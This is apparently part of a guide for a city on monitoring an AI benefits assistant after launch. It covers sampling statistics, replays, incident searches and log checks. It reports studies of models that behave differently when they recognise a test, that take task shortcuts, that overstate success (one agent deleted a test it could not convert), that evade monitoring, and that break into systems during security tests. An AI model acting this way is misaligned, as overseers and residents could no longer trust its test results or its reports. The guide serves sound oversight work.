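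In general, a requirement should cover the system in actual use, and its tests should sample from that use. The city's requirement already covers whatever residents ask, but somebody has to keep measuring whether the system meets it after launch. In M-25-22, the Executive Office of the President requires federal AI contracts to let agencies monitor performance regularly, and suggests doing so quarterly or twice a year.

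### Why an accepted assistant may behave differently

The simplest reason for a difference is that the vendor has changed something. The contract requires notice and a new test for material changes, but a vendor may not realise that a change is material, or may not admit it. For example, adding one sentence to the assistant's instructions could make it answer more briefly and leave out deadlines.

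The questions can also change while the assistant stays the same. Suppose it gets 0.5% of routine questions and 6% of hard ones wrong. If 10% of the questions are hard, its overall error rate is 1.05%. If a benefit reform raises that share to 30%, the error rate rises to 2.15%, which is over the limit. Grading routine and hard questions separately would show that the assistant had not got worse, though residents would still be getting more wrong answers.

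OpenAI's data suggest that such shifts matter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Changes OpenAI made to the system's instructions during deployment may explain part of this variation.

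The third reason is evaluation awareness, the AI counterpart of Volkswagen's software, except that nobody needs to have built it deliberately.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently in it

Some of the strongest models now routinely consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the UK institute's tests of unreleased models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, that model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

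That doesn't mean the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, because a model may identify a situation as a possible test and still behave as it otherwise would.

Another figure for the same model comes closer to measuring behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and had a judging model score how much a sense of being tested had shaped Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The judge linked that sense to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. The objection is fair, because a buyer can do very little with the 43% figure without that information.

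Two studies from November 2026 measured behaviour, and their results differ. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of Volkswagen's cars, which polluted less in tests than on the road. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

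Test situations and real ones are never equally hard, so the gap alone doesn't prove much about awareness. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the aim of the test changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated aim was correct.

In the other, much smaller study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The study covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the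 results very tentative. If they hold up, a test labelled as a benchmark would have understated this model's cheating about fivefold.

A model that never mentions being tested may still behave differently in a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. When they removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, its behaviour still differed by 7 percentage points between test-like and ordinary tasks. In a smaller model, the difference was 65 points. These models were built to show the effect, so the figures don't indicate how common it is in commercial models.

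In ordinary models too, what a model writes is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models. A simple classifier that read each model's internal activity could tell test questions from real users' messages considerably better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign that it thought it was being tested, and the classifier's results were only weakly related to such signs. *Evaluation awareness* is therefore too loose a term for a contract, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness they measure.

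The city can't correct a test score for evaluation awareness, because the effect may raise or lower the score and may change with the next version. A vendor's assurance that its model never mentions being tested is weak evidence that the model behaves the same way in use, and a high rate of such mentions is not a breach. The city should compare the system's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in use, which can reveal a difference whatever its cause.

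It also helps to test with questions that look like real ones. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether complete conversations came from tests or from real users. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from six groups of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of the real ones. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style wording. This is another reason for the city to leave residents' spelling mistakes in its questions.

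### Grading a sample of real answers

The most direct check is to grade what the assistant has told residents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) graded 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. It found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of sessions and severe cases of evading monitoring in about another 2%. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. A grader who saw only the final message would have missed this, so the city's advisers need the record of what the assistant looked up as well as its answer.

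Each quarter, the city draws 500 answers at random from all the assistant's answers. Two advisers grade them as in the acceptance test, working out each correct answer before they see the assistant's reply. They also count the refusals.

At a true error rate of 2%, the city should expect 10 wrong answers in 500, but chance will often produce 12 or 13. The city therefore sets its alarm to trigger at 17 or more.

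| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in one quarter | Chance of at least one alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | About 3% | About 10% |
| 3% | About 33% | About 80% |
| 4% | About 78% | Over 99% |

An assistant with a 1% error rate, which the acceptance test encourages vendors to aim for, will almost never set off the alarm. One at 4% will usually set it off in the first quarter. A 3% rate, however, can easily go unnoticed for six months. At the end of the year, the city can add up the four samples and set a second alarm at 53 wrong answers in 2,000. This alarm also sounds falsely about 3% of the time at a 2% rate, and catches a 3% rate about 84% of the time.

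An alarm does not yet prove a breach, so the city should then grade 1,570 more answers from the same period. As in the acceptance test, 42 or more wrong answers would be good evidence of a breach, and an assistant with a 4% error rate would almost certainly reach that number. The city should fix both numbers in advance so that an official who likes the assistant can't dismiss 18 wrong answers as bad luck.

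At $50 an hour, each quarterly sample costs about $17,000, or $67,000 a year. A city with a low-risk tool could reasonably check it twice a year instead.

### Replaying old questions and rerunning sealed ones

Grading real answers finds problems only after residents have received those answers. To find problems sooner, the city can replay past conversations with a new version before the vendor switches to it. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. They grade these replies, then grade real ones the same way after release to see how well the first grades predicted the second.

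Replays look much more like real use than ordinary tests do. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. For GPT-5.4 and earlier models, forecasts based on replays were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates later observed. The forecasts were most useful when a model's behaviour had changed a lot. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor worked about as well as the forecasts.

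The largest error was in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the live one. Williams and colleagues calculate that with an exact copy of the live system, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

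Even a twofold error is too large for a 2% limit, since the true rate could be 2.4% when the forecast is 1.2%. The city should use replays to find new kinds of mistake before launch, and base acceptance on the sealed test. The city also has to give the new version the same documents, tools and settings that it will have in use. If a rule has changed since the resident asked, the advisers must grade the reply under the rules that the replayed assistant was given.

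Rerunning sealed questions is closest to what the West Virginia researchers did, because it tests the same system under both official and ordinary conditions. The city takes 1,000 unused questions from its reserve and randomly splits them into two groups of 500. It sends the first group through the connection that the evaluator used for the acceptance test, and the second through the public website, from ordinary accounts over several weeks. If the assistant gets 5 of the first group wrong and 20 of the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Residents may be getting a different version, or the assistant may respond differently to something about the test connection.

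The sealed questions also help the advisers find the cause of an alarm. If the assistant has got worse on both the sealed questions and real ones, somebody has probably changed the system. If it has got worse only on real ones, residents are probably asking different things. Before drawing either conclusion, the advisers should check that the reference answers are still correct.

### Investigating incidents

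Random samples rarely include the worst mistakes, so the city also needs to follow up complaints, successful appeals and reports from its own staff. Suppose the assistant wrongly told a resident that she could not claim housing support. The city should find out which rule the assistant got wrong, search the records for everyone who asked about it, and contact those who may have lost money. It should also add similar questions to the next test.

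The search has to be wide. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 records, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident. The company came across those records in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

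Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, but the gap came to light only because an outside evaluator needed the records. The city should likewise have someone other than the vendor check which records a search covered.

Incident reports can't replace the quarterly sample, because they don't give an error rate. A resident who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. A rise in complaints may mean that the assistant has got worse, or only that the city has made its complaint form easier to find.

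### When a hospital checked the vendor's figures

The best-known case of a customer contradicting a vendor's figures involves Epic, a US company that sells medical records software. Epic offered hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

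The researchers measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but in Michigan the figure was 63%. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

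Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before they use the model. Moving the alert level would have changed the numbers of missed cases and false alarms, but the 63% doesn't depend on that level. Retraining the model on the hospital's own patients might have helped. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began to recommend such retraining. Different definitions of sepsis may also explain part of the gap.

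The model has since changed, so these figures don't measure how the version Epic sells today performs. The hospital could check the vendor's claim because it had both the scores and the patients' records, but many buyers of AI services have neither.

### What checks in use can miss

If the vendor keeps the only log, it decides what the city can sample. It might leave out conversations that ended in an error message, or lose a day's records by accident. The city can avoid most of these gaps by running the chat window on its own website and saving each question and answer there. The city still needs the vendor's record of which version replied and which documents that version used, so the contract should require the vendor to send these details with every answer.

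A city that has to rely on the vendor's log can at least test whether it is complete. Staff could ask 50 questions through the website over a month, note the times, and look for all 50 in the log. If the log were missing one conversation in 20 at random, staff would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of theirs missing. This test would not catch a vendor that deleted only the conversations residents had complained about, so the city should look those up separately.

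Written reasoning in the log is a useful clue to why an assistant went wrong, but the city shouldn't rely on it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Privacy also limits the sample, because residents tell a benefits assistant about their illnesses, debts and divorces. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models. They removed identifying details and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Their rates therefore apply only to the conversations that remained. If residents who are fleeing a violent partner tend to opt out of the city's checks, the sample will include few of the answers they get. The city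 can reduce the problem by having its own advisers, who already handle such cases, read the conversations on its own computers. For residents who still opt out, it can test the system with invented questions of the same kind.

Outside researchers usually can't see real conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 as a substitute. Estimates from these chats of how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real use were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work as for the rest. An estimate within a factor of three is good enough to tell a common fault from a rare one, but if the estimate is 2%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 6%.

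The advisers can't always tell whether the assistant answered a real resident correctly. The city's test questions come with enough facts to settle them or a note that they can't be settled, but a real resident may never mention that her son has moved out. If the advisers can't judge 50 of the 500 answers and find 8 of the other 450 wrong, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.6%. Leaving out the 50 would understate the error rate if the assistant does worst on complicated cases. The city should instead ask some of the residents who received those 50 answers for the missing facts, with their consent, and report how many answers remain unjudged.

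Some harms also take a long time to appear. A resident who claims too much on the assistant's advice may hear nothing until a review a year later, when the city asks for the money back. With residents' consent, the city can link a sample of conversations to later decisions on their claims and look for answers that those decisions contradict. This requires keeping conversations for a year or two, much longer than the quarterly check needs, so the city should keep only the linked sample that long and delete the rest.
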